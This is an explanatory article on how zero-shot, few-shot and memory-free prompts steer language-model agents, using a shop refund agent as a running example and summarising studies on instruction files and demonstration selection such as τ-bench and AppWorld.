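# Zero-shot, few-shot and memory-free prompts for AI agents, and how prompts are tuned by trial and error

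## What a language-model agent reads before each action

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word in a text is. Software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database or editing a file, receives the result as more text, and chooses again until it has finished the task.

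Developers steer an agent largely through its context, which is all the text the model reads before each action. The prompt is the part that someone wrote in advance to steer the agent. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions but no worked examples of the task, while a few-shot prompt contains one or more worked examples, known as demonstrations or "shots". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, set out this distinction. The context may also hold a record of what the agent did earlier. An agent that works without such a record is memory-free.

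### The model and the harness

The harness is the software around the model that assembles the context, runs the tools and returns the results. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the popular definition of an agent as an equation, agent = model + harness, and likens it to Newton's second law because both relate two undefined terms and are useful anyway. The equation is useful because it separates two ways of improving an agent. Developers can train the model, which changes its weights, or change the harness and leave the weights alone. Prompts are part of the harness, and Liu describes designing a harness as largely trial and error.

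An agent needs a harness because a model produces only text. To look up an order, the model writes a line such as find_order("1182") in a format the harness recognises, and the harness runs the lookup. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists more duties for the harness, including deciding what goes into the model's input, which tools the model may call, where the agent stores information and when it must stop.

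Models process text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle in one call. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020, while OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that 2026 model. Software picks each output token at random, weighted by probabilities the model has computed, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

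In mathematical terms the model is a function p that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce a longer output, software draws one token, appends it, and applies p again. The probability of a whole output x₁, x₂, …, xₙ after a context C is therefore a product:

P(x₁ … xₙ | C) = p(x₁ | C) × p(x₂ | C, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | C, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

C appears in every factor, so changing a word in the prompt can change the probability of every token that follows, including those that name the tool to call.

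### One request, step by step

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent with three tools. The find_order tool takes an order number and returns the order's details, refund sends the customer's money back, and reply sends the customer a message. The shop allows refunds only on orders delivered within the past 30 days. The agent's system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every user request, contains that rule and an instruction to look up an order before refunding it.

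On 20 June a customer writes that the kettle in order 1182 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The harness assembles the first context: the system prompt, a description of each tool, today's date and the customer's message. The model has no clock, so it could not apply a 30-day rule without the date. The model produces a thought, that it needs the delivery date before it can decide, and an action, find_order("1182"). The harness runs the lookup and gets back the text "kettle, $35, delivered 8 June". It appends this result, called the observation, to the context along with the thought and the action.

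The harness calls the model a second time, with the longer text. The model writes a new thought, which calculates that 8 June was 12 days ago, inside the limit, and a new action, refund("1182"). The tool reports that it has issued a $35 refund. On the third call, the model receives all of this text and writes a reply to the customer, which ends the run.

If the kettle had arrived on 2 May, 49 days earlier, the agent should have refused the refund and explained why. The refund tool does not enforce the 30-day rule, which appears only in the prompt. The tool pays out on any order number it receives.

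Real systems mix the two arrangements. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated shop and airline customers, with the company's policy as the system prompt. The tools enforce some of the restrictions. For example, an attempt to use a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error, however the developer words the prompt. Other restrictions appear only in the prompt. The airline's baggage allowance varies with membership status and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. No tool checks the shop's 30-day limit either, so whether the agent keeps to it depends on how the model responds to the prompt.

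### The loop as a formula

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, write one step of this loop as

rₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | c, hₜ)

The letter r stands for a thought (a piece of reasoning) and a for an action. The sign ~ means that software draws the left-hand side at random from the distribution on the right, and the vertical bar means "given". The term c covers the prompt and the task, here the shop's instructions and the customer's message. The term hₜ is the history after t steps:

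hₜ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where each o is an observation. The harness runs the action aₜ₊₁, obtains oₜ₊₁, and appends the new thought, action and observation to form hₜ₊₁. The history starts empty. The complete record at the end of the task is the agent's trajectory, and the kettle request produces a trajectory of three steps.

P and c stay the same from one step to the next, and only h grows. The agent looked up the order at step one and paid the refund at step two because the delivery date had entered h in between.

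Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the alternation of thoughts, actions and observations in *ReAct*. They treated a thought as a kind of action that has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation. It only adds text to the context, which influences what the model produces next. Working out "12 days, inside the limit" doesn't change the shop's database, but it makes the refund call more likely.

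The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to supply the history each time. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) calls this property "stateless". In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, every request to the model contains the whole conversation so far, including the tool calls and their results (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The total amount of text sent therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. To save computation, the service reuses its earlier work wherever the new text begins exactly as the old text did, which gives engineers a reason to put fixed instructions first and to append rather than edit. For example, when a user changes the working directory mid-conversation, Codex adds a new message about the change and leaves the old one as it was.

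The h that the model receives can be shorter than the full record. Codex replaces a long conversation with a condensed version once the token count passes a threshold. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks for overflow after every tool result and compacts the context if necessary. According to *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the service drops the model's earlier thinking from the history once the user sends a new message.

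### The parts of the context

A full context has up to six main parts:

- The system prompt, which for the shop includes the 30-day rule.
- Tool descriptions, which give each tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it takes.
- Demonstrations, if the developer has supplied any. The shop might include a past refund request with every step of a correct solution.
- Stored notes, if the agent keeps them, such as a line saved last week about a courier that records deliveries a day late.
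- The history of the present task.
- The user's request.

Harnesses usually also add a few facts about the surroundings, such as the date for the shop's agent or the current folder for Codex. In OpenAI's interface, every message has a role. Bolin ranks the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier messages). These roles give the context some structure, but the model still receives all of it as one sequence of tokens.

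The user's request is often the smallest part of what an agent reads. Anthropic's *Jelajahi jendela konteks*, the Indonesian edition of a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, simulates a session with illustrative token counts. The system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, the project's instruction file 1,800 and the agent's notes from earlier sessions 680. With four smaller items, the total reaches 7,850 tokens before the user types anything. The user then asks for a bug fix in 45 tokens, and the agent reads four files that add another 6,900. In *τ-bench*, input text made up about 96% of the cost of running the customer-service agent, mainly because of the long policy and the tool definitions.

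The choice of text matters even when the context window is large. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, all models recall information from the context less accurately as the number of tokens rises, though the decline is gentler in some. The post recommends using the smallest set of informative tokens that will produce the behaviour the developer wants. Besides adding to the processing cost, each rule in a long list competes for the model's attention with the other rules and the customer's message.

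### Fixed weights, changing text

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a model in use does not learn in the usual machine-learning sense, because its parameters stay frozen after training. If the shop's agent handles its hundredth request better than its first, with the same model and tools, either the text it reads has changed or random sampling happened to produce a better response.

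How much the prompt matters depends on what the model has already learned in training. Yao, Shinn and colleagues tested this in 2024 with an ablation, in which they deleted the policy from the system prompt and kept the model and tools the same. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. They attribute the difference to the rules. The shop's were close to common sense, so an agent could often act correctly without reading them, while the airline's were intricate and arbitrary. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, fell only from 10.8% to 9.6% on the airline tasks, apparently because it could not apply the complicated rules even when it had them. Models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are out of date, but the reasoning still applies to the kettle example. A model may well have learned in training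 that shops limit refunds by date, but only the prompt can supply this shop's limit of 30 days.

In machine-learning papers, "prompt tuning" often refers to a method from *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021). The method replaces words at the model's input with lists of numbers called "soft prompts". An algorithm adjusts these numbers with the same kind of calculation that trains a model, but leaves the model's own weights unchanged. This is easily confused with prompt revision, in which a person or a program rewrites the prompt in ordinary, readable text and tests the result.

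### Two separate questions

It is easy to run together two properties of an agent's context. One is whether the prompt contains demonstrations. The other is whether the agent keeps a record of its past. Both can put the text of a trajectory in front of the model, which is probably why people mix them up, but a demonstration shows how to solve some other task and the history shows what this agent has done on this one. A developer can include either without the other. For the shop's agent the four combinations look like this:

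| | No record of the past | Record of the past |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Rules, tool descriptions, the customer's request and the latest tool result | The same, with all earlier steps and any stored notes |
| Few-shot prompt | Rules, tool descriptions, solved refund cases, the customer's request and the latest tool result | The same, with all earlier steps and any stored notes |

The agent that handled the kettle had no demonstrations in its prompt and kept the history of the request, so it belongs in the top right cell. The customer-service agents in *τ-bench* belong there too. Yao, Zhao and colleagues gave the original ReAct agents between one and six demonstrations, depending on the task, and the full history of the current task, so those agents belong in the bottom right cell.

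The left-hand column uses "memory-free" in the strict sense, meaning that the agent acts only on its prompt, the task and the current observation, so the formula becomes P(· | c, oₜ). In a weaker sense, a memory-free agent keeps its history during a task but loses it when the next task begins. The shop's agent is memory-free in this weaker sense if it begins serving each customer with an empty history and no notes.

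A strictly memory-free agent could still complete the kettle request, because each observation happens to contain enough information for the next step. The agent reads the delivery date and issues the refund, then reads the refund confirmation and replies to the customer. A message about two orders would be harder. After refunding the second order, the model would read the customer's request and the latest confirmation, but nothing about the first refund. Unless the order record showed that refund, the agent might well pay it again.

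## Prompts that contain instructions but no examples

Writing out the term c from the loop formula, which covers the prompt and the task, makes the definition of a zero-shot prompt exact:

c = (I, d₁, …, d_K, x)

I stands for the instructions, including the tool descriptions, and x for the task at hand. Each of the K demonstrations d pairs a task other than x with a correct answer or, for an agent, with a trajectory that solves it. A zero-shot prompt has K = 0, so c = (I, x).

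Brown and colleagues called a prompt with one demonstration (K = 1) one-shot. Their few-shot prompts held as many demonstrations as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. They illustrated the terms with a translation task, which *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces. The zero-shot prompt is "Translate English to French:" followed on the next line by "cheese =>". The one-shot prompt inserts a solved pair, "sea otter => loutre de mer", between the two lines. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from such a prompt or only recognises one from its training.

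"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" calls the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases. Someone asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash can't tell which columns it should have, and a single example would show them. An agent with a zero-shot prompt has to fill gaps like this from what its model learned in training.

### What the agent has to supply

A zero-shot system prompt for the shop's agent might read:

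> You answer messages from customers of an online kitchen shop. Look up an order with find_order before you refund it. Refund only orders that arrived within the past 30 days. If you cannot refund an order, use reply to explain why.

The harness adds the tool descriptions, the date and the customer's message about the cracked kettle. None of this text shows anyone handling a refund request.

The agent has to get the format right, because the harness can run find_order("1182") but not "I'll check order 1182 for you". The agent also has to work out whatever the prompt leaves out of the procedure. The prompt puts the lookup before the refund, but it omits the subtraction that turns 8 June into 12 days, and it doesn't cover a customer who forgets to give an order number. A sensible agent would ask for the number.

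Unstated norms are harder to notice, because the task can look finished without them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, gave three low-cost models 121 programming tasks from open-source projects. They checked the results against functional tests and each project's own norms. In one task, an agent extended a function in Jinja, a Python library. The code passed all 171 functional checks, but the agent left out a changelog entry, which Jinja's contribution guide requires and the task description had not mentioned.

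Without extra guidance, the agents met an average of 43% to 52% of the norms that the task descriptions left out, depending on the model. They met 88% to 96% of the norms about how the code behaves, such as compatibility with existing code, but only 25% to 34% of those about tests, documentation, changelogs and style. Training seems to have taught these models a good deal about what working code looks like, but much less about what else a particular project requires. Stronger models may do better.

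### Borderline cases

Many prompts contain text that looks like an example, but it counts as one only if it pairs another task with a correct response to that task.

A prompt that includes an output template but no examples is still zero-shot, because the template sets the form of an answer without answering any question. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested a model on multiple-choice questions with such a template, asking for a last line of the form "Answer: $LETTER".

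Tool descriptions are harder to classify. A sample call such as `find_order("1182")` shows the syntax but not when to use the tool, so it belongs with the instructions. If the description adds "When a customer reports that order 1182 arrived broken, call `find_order("1182")`", it demonstrates one step by pairing a situation with the right action. A rule with a case attached, such as "a kettle that arrived 49 days ago does not qualify", also demonstrates a decision, though not the sequence of actions. People who compare zero-shot with few-shot prompts would do well to publish the prompts in full, because a single clause can change how a prompt is classified.

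The cue "Let's think step by step" is an instruction that works unchanged for any task. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, placed it at the start of the model's answer. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another arithmetic set. It did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions. These figures are historical, since many current models reason before they answer without the cue.

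Their method called the model twice. The first call produced the reasoning. The second sent back the question and the reasoning, followed by an unfinished sentence that the model completed with its answer in the right format. The second prompt therefore contained worked reasoning, but the model had written it about the question being asked. In the loop formula, that text is history, so K is still 0.

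A model may also have been trained on very similar tasks. Suppose one model was trained on thousands of refund requests and another on none. Both run zero-shot on the shop's prompt, because K counts only the examples in the context. A high zero-shot score therefore does not show that a model can handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

### "Zero-shot" in the sense of "without further training"

"Zero-shot" has also had a looser meaning. Brown and colleagues warned in a footnote that people used "zero-shot transfer" for any method that doesn't change the model's weights, even when the prompt includes demonstrations.

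Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, used "zero-shot" in this sense, to mean without extra training. They asked GPT-3 and an early OpenAI code model to break household tasks, such as making breakfast, into steps for a simulated home called VirtualHome. Every prompt opened with an example task and its plan, so K was 1 by the definition above. The final version of the method chose the example from 204 tasks with known plans by finding the one whose name was most similar to the new task. For "Apply lotion" it chose "Shave".

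One example did not ensure the right format, either. Only 18% of the plans could run in the simulator, partly because the models wrote steps such as "open TV" where VirtualHome expected "switch on TV". Huang and colleagues raised the figure to 79% by choosing an example similar to the task and replacing each step with the closest permitted action as the model wrote the plan, but human judges rated the resulting plans somewhat less correct.

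### How zero-shot prompts became the usual starting point

The ReAct agents of 2022 relied on demonstrations. In *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built what was, to their knowledge, the first agent to control a computer without demonstrations. They tested it on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web-page tasks such as ticking boxes or finding an item in a menu. The prompt described three kinds of action (clicking, typing and pressing special keys) with templates such as "click id=...", but included no record of anyone completing a task.

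The agent's model read a simplified list of the elements on the screen and used a single call to plan every action it could take there. The harness then carried out the plan. If the attempt failed, the model identified the earliest wrong action and gave a replacement. On the next attempt, the harness repeated the steps before the mistake and then took the replacement action. It also removed the identifiers of elements that the agent had clicked in error, which discouraged the model from choosing them again.

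With Google's PaLM 2, the agent completed 96.4% of runs at the first attempt on one-action tasks, and 94.0% on tasks that needed several actions on one screen. Tasks that spanned several screens were harder. On 11 of these that other researchers had also used, it completed 73.5% of runs at the first attempt and 87.3% within five attempts. Two few-shot agents, which saw more of the page than a user would, scored 85.8% and 89.7%. In 2023, a zero-shot agent could therefore roughly match few-shot agents on such tasks if it was allowed to retry. The agent was not memory-free, because it kept a record of its failed actions between attempts.

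Models have since come to learn in training much of what demonstrations used to provide in the prompt. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, and after a line such as "Refund only orders that arrived within the past 30 days", a likely continuation is another clause of the refund policy. Demonstrations set up a pattern that makes a response in the same style the most probable continuation. Instruction tuning instead trains the model on many instructions paired with good responses. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), an instruction-tuned model called FLAN beat GPT-3 in over 80% of zero-shot evaluations, although it had 137 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion.

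Developers now also train models on the work of agents. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, note that companies train their models to use the tools in their own harnesses. Such a model has already learned the format for tool calls and much of the procedure before anyone writes a prompt. Demonstrations also take effort to write and add tokens to every call, so developers have good reason to start with instructions alone and see where the agent fails.

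Kassis's experiments show how short a workable prompt can be. An agent running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash received unlabelled biological datasets, each with a difficult question. Its system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The user message contained the question, a list of files and four rules, including a time limit of about 20 minutes and the format of the final line. The agent chose its own analyses and could install its own software. It solved an average of 56.7% of the 60 problems.

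### How much longer instructions help

If so short a prompt gets an agent that far, it isn't obvious what several pages of instructions would add. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. Developers write standing instructions for them in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the harness places these files in the context when a session begins, so they are in effect long additions to I. The census *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98.2% of projects' instruction sets, most often about code conventions, building the software or the agent's workflow.

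Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether the files help agents finish their work. They assembled 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Each task was to fix a bug or add a feature, and the agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests. Four agents attempted every task with no file, with a file that the agent's own software had generated, and with the developers' file. They also used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark. Its projects have no developer-written files, so the comparison there was only between generated files and no file.

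Success rates on the 138 new tasks were as follows:

| Agent and model | No file | Machine-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, machine-written files lowered success by about 2 percentage points on these tasks and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. These differences could easily be due to chance. The only statistically significant difference in success was the developer-written files' lead of about four points over the machine-written ones. The effect on cost was clearer. Machine-written files made each task 20% more expensive on SWE-bench Lite and 23% more expensive on the new tasks, and developer-written files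 added about 19%.

The agents followed the instructions in the files, so disobedience does not explain the lack of benefit. With a file in the context, they ran more tests, searched more files and used more of the project's own tools. They used uv, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of that gap may exist because projects that mention uv are also the ones that need it. Still, the extra testing and searching fits the rise in cost, and most of the work the agents did to follow the files made no difference to whether the code passed.

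Many files also contain an overview of the project, meant to help the agent find its way around, but agents with an overview took no fewer steps to reach the files they needed to change. The overviews apparently held useful information that the agents could normally find elsewhere, because when Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the projects, machine-written files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' own.

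*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reported a similar result in July 2026 with newer models. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times under each of three conditions, for 288 scored runs. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no instruction file and 55.6% with the whole file in its context. Codex passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. In the third condition, the agents could look things up in a set of reference pages, which didn't help either.

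Khatri calculated that this small experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect, and that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. It also overlaps with the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, because both used tasks from a project called opshin. The experiment is more useful for its close look at the failures. In one task, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a rejection. In another, it knew the relevant rule from reading the code but implemented the check incorrectly. Khatri concluded that these agents lacked skill at the task rather than knowledge of the project, and an instruction file was unlikely to supply that skill.

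Files can change how an agent works even when they don't change the result. The opshin file contains a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and finished about 24% sooner. This result comes from five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory. But it may help explain why studies disagree about cost, because a file can lead the agent to skip slow tests, which saves money, or to run more tests, which adds to the cost. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files were associated with a 28.6% drop in running time and a 16.6% drop in token use.

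Outside programming, Kassis tested much longer prompts, each written for a particular scientific profession. The median prompt is about 2,500 words long and covers a field's methods, tools, common errors and reporting standards. The results were disappointing, even though Kassis works for K-Dense, the organisation that publishes the prompts, and so had an interest in better ones.

On nine sets of science questions, the matching profile lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points compared with "You are a helpful assistant". The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.5 to +0.2, which rules out all but a tiny average gain on these questions. A profile from an unrelated profession did about as well as the matching one, and so did the profile's opening sentence alone, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician." *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) likewise found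 that telling a model it is an expert does not reliably make it more accurate. The full profiles also made each successful call 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive.

The profile did more harm on the 60 biological data problems, where the agent's average success rate fell from 56.7% to 46.7%. Most of this loss was probably due to the profile's length. Each run ended after 35 minutes or 600,000 tokens, and the harness sent the profile again on every call. A profile of median length, roughly 4,800 tokens, would use 192,000 tokens over 40 calls, almost a third of the token limit. Agents with the profile hit one of the limits in 88 of 180 runs, against 61 of 180 without it. Among the runs that finished in the first round, success was almost identical, at 87.9% and 87.8%. That comparison leaves out the problems on which agents ran out of time or tokens, so the profile may still have affected the quality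 of the analysis. With a larger budget, the 10-point gap might well shrink.

### Rules that an agent cannot infer

Most of the instructions in these experiments gave agents information they already had or could find themselves. A Python project's layout is visible in its folders, and a capable model has been trained on a great deal of text about bioinformatics. The shop's 30-day limit, by contrast, can only come from the prompt. Khatri leaves open the question of whether a file would help if it contained a fact that "the agent provably cannot infer".

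The *τ-bench* ablation suggests that it would, since deleting the policy hurt GPT-4o far more on the airline tasks, which have arbitrary rules, than on the shop tasks. Consistent with this, Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers, based on their own results, to limit these files to requirements that the project's documentation does not already cover, such as unusual conventions.

Their experiment could have given agents little credit for following such conventions, because it scored them on whether their code passed tests. Omitting Jinja's changelog entry would not have lowered an agent's score. He and colleagues measured compliance with conventions separately from test results. They built a system that collects a project's conventions in advance, checks each against the code and documentation, and gives the agent the resulting list. Compliance with conventions about tests, documentation,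 changelogs and style rose from 25–34% to 33–49%, depending on the model. The share of tasks that passed all the functional tests also rose, by 6 to 9 points, but not by a statistically significant amount. A study that looked only at the functional tests would therefore have missed most of the effect of these instructions.

Machine-written instruction files may do badly partly because they leave out specific requirements. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) compared generated instructions with those that developers had written for the same projects. Only 19.4% fully preserved the developers' intent. Another 61.2% partly preserved it, typically keeping a section's general purpose but dropping particular requirements or conditions. For example, a file might keep "write tests" but drop "add an entry to the changelog", which an agent is less likely to do without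 being told.

Agents do not always follow written instructions. Voria and colleagues examined 621 instruction files and 6,541 changes that agents had made to real projects, and used small programs to check whether each change obeyed the relevant instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those that agents followed consistently and those that they practically never followed. This split is partly due to the fact that about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one change, which forces a score of 0% or 100%. In a manual review of a sample of the checking programs, only 71% correctly tested what they were meant to test. Voria and colleagues also had no comparison without the files, so an agent that complied might have done the same thing unprompted, for instance by copying the style of the surrounding code.

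## Prompts that contain worked examples

A few-shot prompt contains at least one demonstration, so K ≥ 1 in the formula c = (I, d₁, …, d_K, x). Researchers call it in-context learning when demonstrations improve a model's answers without changing its weights. The demonstration in Brown and colleagues' translation prompt was just a question and its answer. A demonstration for an agent is usually longer because it includes actions and their results.

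The developer of the shop's agent could add this example to the system prompt:

> Example. Today is 3 March. A customer reports that the toaster in order 0977 has stopped working and asks for a refund. Thought: I need the delivery date. Action: find_order("0977"). Observation: toaster, $28, delivered 10 January. Thought: That was 52 days ago, which is over the 30-day limit. Action: reply("I'm sorry, but we can only refund orders that arrived within the past 30 days.")

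The agent would read this before the message about the cracked kettle. It can't repeat the ending, because the kettle arrived 12 days ago and qualifies for a refund.

### What a demonstration can convey

The toaster example most obviously shows the output format. The call find_order("0977") appears exactly as the harness needs it, and thoughts alternate with actions. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which needed thousands of agent trajectories as data, used demonstrations to show agents the output format and to keep their behaviour steady from task to task.

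The example also shows that a polite refusal is one of the allowed answers. In a classification task, demonstrations similarly show which labels exist, such as "positive" and "negative". The example also shows the procedure, including the subtraction of dates that the shop's instructions leave out. It contains facts about the environment too, such as the form in which find_order returns an order. An agent in unfamiliar software may need those facts most.

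Early agents seem to have depended heavily on the procedure in their examples. The original ReAct agents worked on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with two demonstrations for each of its six task types. These demonstrations averaged between 590 and 935 tokens each, according to *StateAct* (2024). *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the agents' success on ALFWorld mainly to how closely the examples resembled the new task, rather than to ReAct's alternation of thoughts and actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance.

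### Whole trajectories and short snippets

A question-and-answer demonstration is short and has to be given to the model only once. An agent calls the model many times, so its developer must also decide how much of a past trajectory to show, at which steps, and where in the context. Gupta and colleagues compared three arrangements.

The simplest method is to show whole trajectories. Before the run, the harness picks them by comparing the new task's description with those of solved tasks, and places them in c, ahead of the new task. They stay there for every step, including steps where they don't help.

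Short snippets avoid some of that waste. After each thought, the harness searches the stored trajectories for similar thoughts and copies out the matching step and the one after it. If the shop's agent writes that it needs a delivery date, the harness might find a past step with the same thought, the find_order call and its result. It adds up to two snippets after the history, and the model sees them for one step only. With sₜ for the current snippets, the loop formula becomes

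rₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | c, hₜ, sₜ)

Gupta and colleagues put snippets last because models tend to give extra weight to recent text. This also leaves the start of the context unchanged, which lets services like the one OpenAI runs for Codex reuse their earlier processing of that text.

The third arrangement splits the task into subtasks and shows the agent examples of similar subtasks. These examples are much shorter than whole trajectories, so more of them fit in the prompt. But the agent did worse than an ordinary ReAct agent, probably because it had to write its plan before it had seen any results.

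All three need a stock of solved tasks, and most benchmarks provide only a way to check an answer. Gupta and colleagues had the agent produce its own. It attempted 147 practice tasks, and the harness kept the trajectories that passed the tests and used them as demonstrations when the agent retried the rest. After several rounds it had solved 141. (A stock like this can also serve as an agent's memory, if it keeps growing while the agent works.)

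### Choosing examples by similarity or as a set

The usual way to choose demonstrations is to rank solved tasks by their similarity to the new one and take the top few. One measure, cosine similarity, has a separate model turn each task description into a list of numbers and compares the directions in which the two lists point. Another, BERTScore-Recall, works token by token. If the new task's description has tokens t₁ to tₙ, the score of a solved task with description xᵢ is, in its simplest form,

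score(i) = (1/n) Σⱼ max_{w in xᵢ} sim(tⱼ, w)

For each token of the new description, this finds the most similar token w in the old one, then averages the results.

Ranking can choose examples that repeat each other. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a cracked kettle and also asks when a toaster will arrive. The two most similar past requests might both be about cracked kettles, leaving the agent with no example of a delivery question. Gupta and colleagues therefore also scored whole sets of examples:

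score(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ max_{i in S} max_{w in xᵢ} sim(tⱼ, w)

Each token now counts once, scored by its best match anywhere in the set S. A second kettle request adds almost nothing to the score, while a delivery question covers words the first example missed. The harness builds the set greedily, adding whichever example raises the score most.

Both methods use only task descriptions. Two tasks with similar descriptions can need different steps, and the harness can't determine which steps a new task needs until the agent has done it.

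### The AppWorld experiment

Gupta and colleagues tested these choices in June 2025 on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, including ones for email, payments, shopping and music. The agent acts by writing Python code that calls the apps' 457 functions. It solves a task only if the tests find every required change and no others. The main test set has 168 tasks, from 56 scenarios with three variants each.

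The agent ran on GPT-4o, in the version OpenAI released in August 2024. These were the results with whole trajectories as demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Tasks solved | Tasks solved in repeated runs | Scenarios with all three variants solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One, hand-written, the same for every task | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
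| One random agent trajectory | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| One, the most similar by cosine similarity | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two random agent trajectories | 58.9% | 45.8% | 33.9% | 13.8 |
| Two, the most similar by BERTScore-Recall | 64.9% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 12.2 |
| Two, chosen as a set | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

The first demonstration produced most of the improvement. One hand-written example, which often had little to do with the task, raised the success rate by 15.5 percentage points. A random trajectory from the agent's own successes added another 8.3 points, perhaps because the hand-written example was a simplified version of what an agent really does. Picking the most similar trajectory added 5.1 points more.

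Adding a second demonstration raised the share of tasks solved much less than adding the first, and the agent solved no more tasks with two random trajectories than with one. Choosing examples as a set beat ranking them by 0.9 points, or about one and a half tasks out of 168. On the stricter measure, which requires solving all three variants of a scenario, the difference was two scenarios out of 56. This is weak evidence for choosing examples as a set, though the idea makes sense. The evidence for using relevant examples is much stronger, especially on consistency. The agent solved all three variants of 15.2% of scenarios without demonstrations and 53.6% with the best prompt.

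Whole trajectories are expensive because the harness resends them with every call. Each additional trajectory added on the order of 100,000 tokens per task, and going from one to two raised the average cost by 40%. A trajectory of 8,000 tokens would add up to 100,000 after 12 or 13 steps.

Snippets added very little overhead and generally helped, but they didn't improve the best result. With two trajectories chosen as a set, the agent solved 65.8% of tasks with or without snippets.

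A harder set of 417 tasks included apps that none of the demonstrations used. With two well-chosen trajectories in its prompt, the agent still solved 38.7% of these tasks, compared with 33.6% with the hand-written example. Since the trajectories contained no facts about the new apps, the agent must have learned something more general from them, such as to look up a function before calling it. GPT-4o's trajectories, with snippets, also helped the smaller and weaker GPT-4o-mini, raising its success rate by 14.3 points over the hand-written example.

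### A partial check on a newer model

GPT-4o is now an old model. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest check of whether the result holds for newer models, running AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.1. The agent solved 63.7% of the 168 main tasks with the benchmark's official ReAct prompt, and 64.3%, or one more task, when demonstrations filled the rest of the context window. The share of scenarios in which it solved all three variants rose from 42.9% to 46.4%. On the harder set, success rose more clearly, from 41.5% to 46.0%.

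This is not a replication of Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Their hand-written example came from AppWorld's developers, so the official prompt is probably closer to their second row than to their first. Zhang and colleagues also included every training example that would fit, instead of choosing relevant ones. Their experiment suggests that a newer model with a decent prompt gains little from many extra examples on familiar apps. It does not show how the model would do with no examples, or with two good ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, but not with plain demonstrations added.

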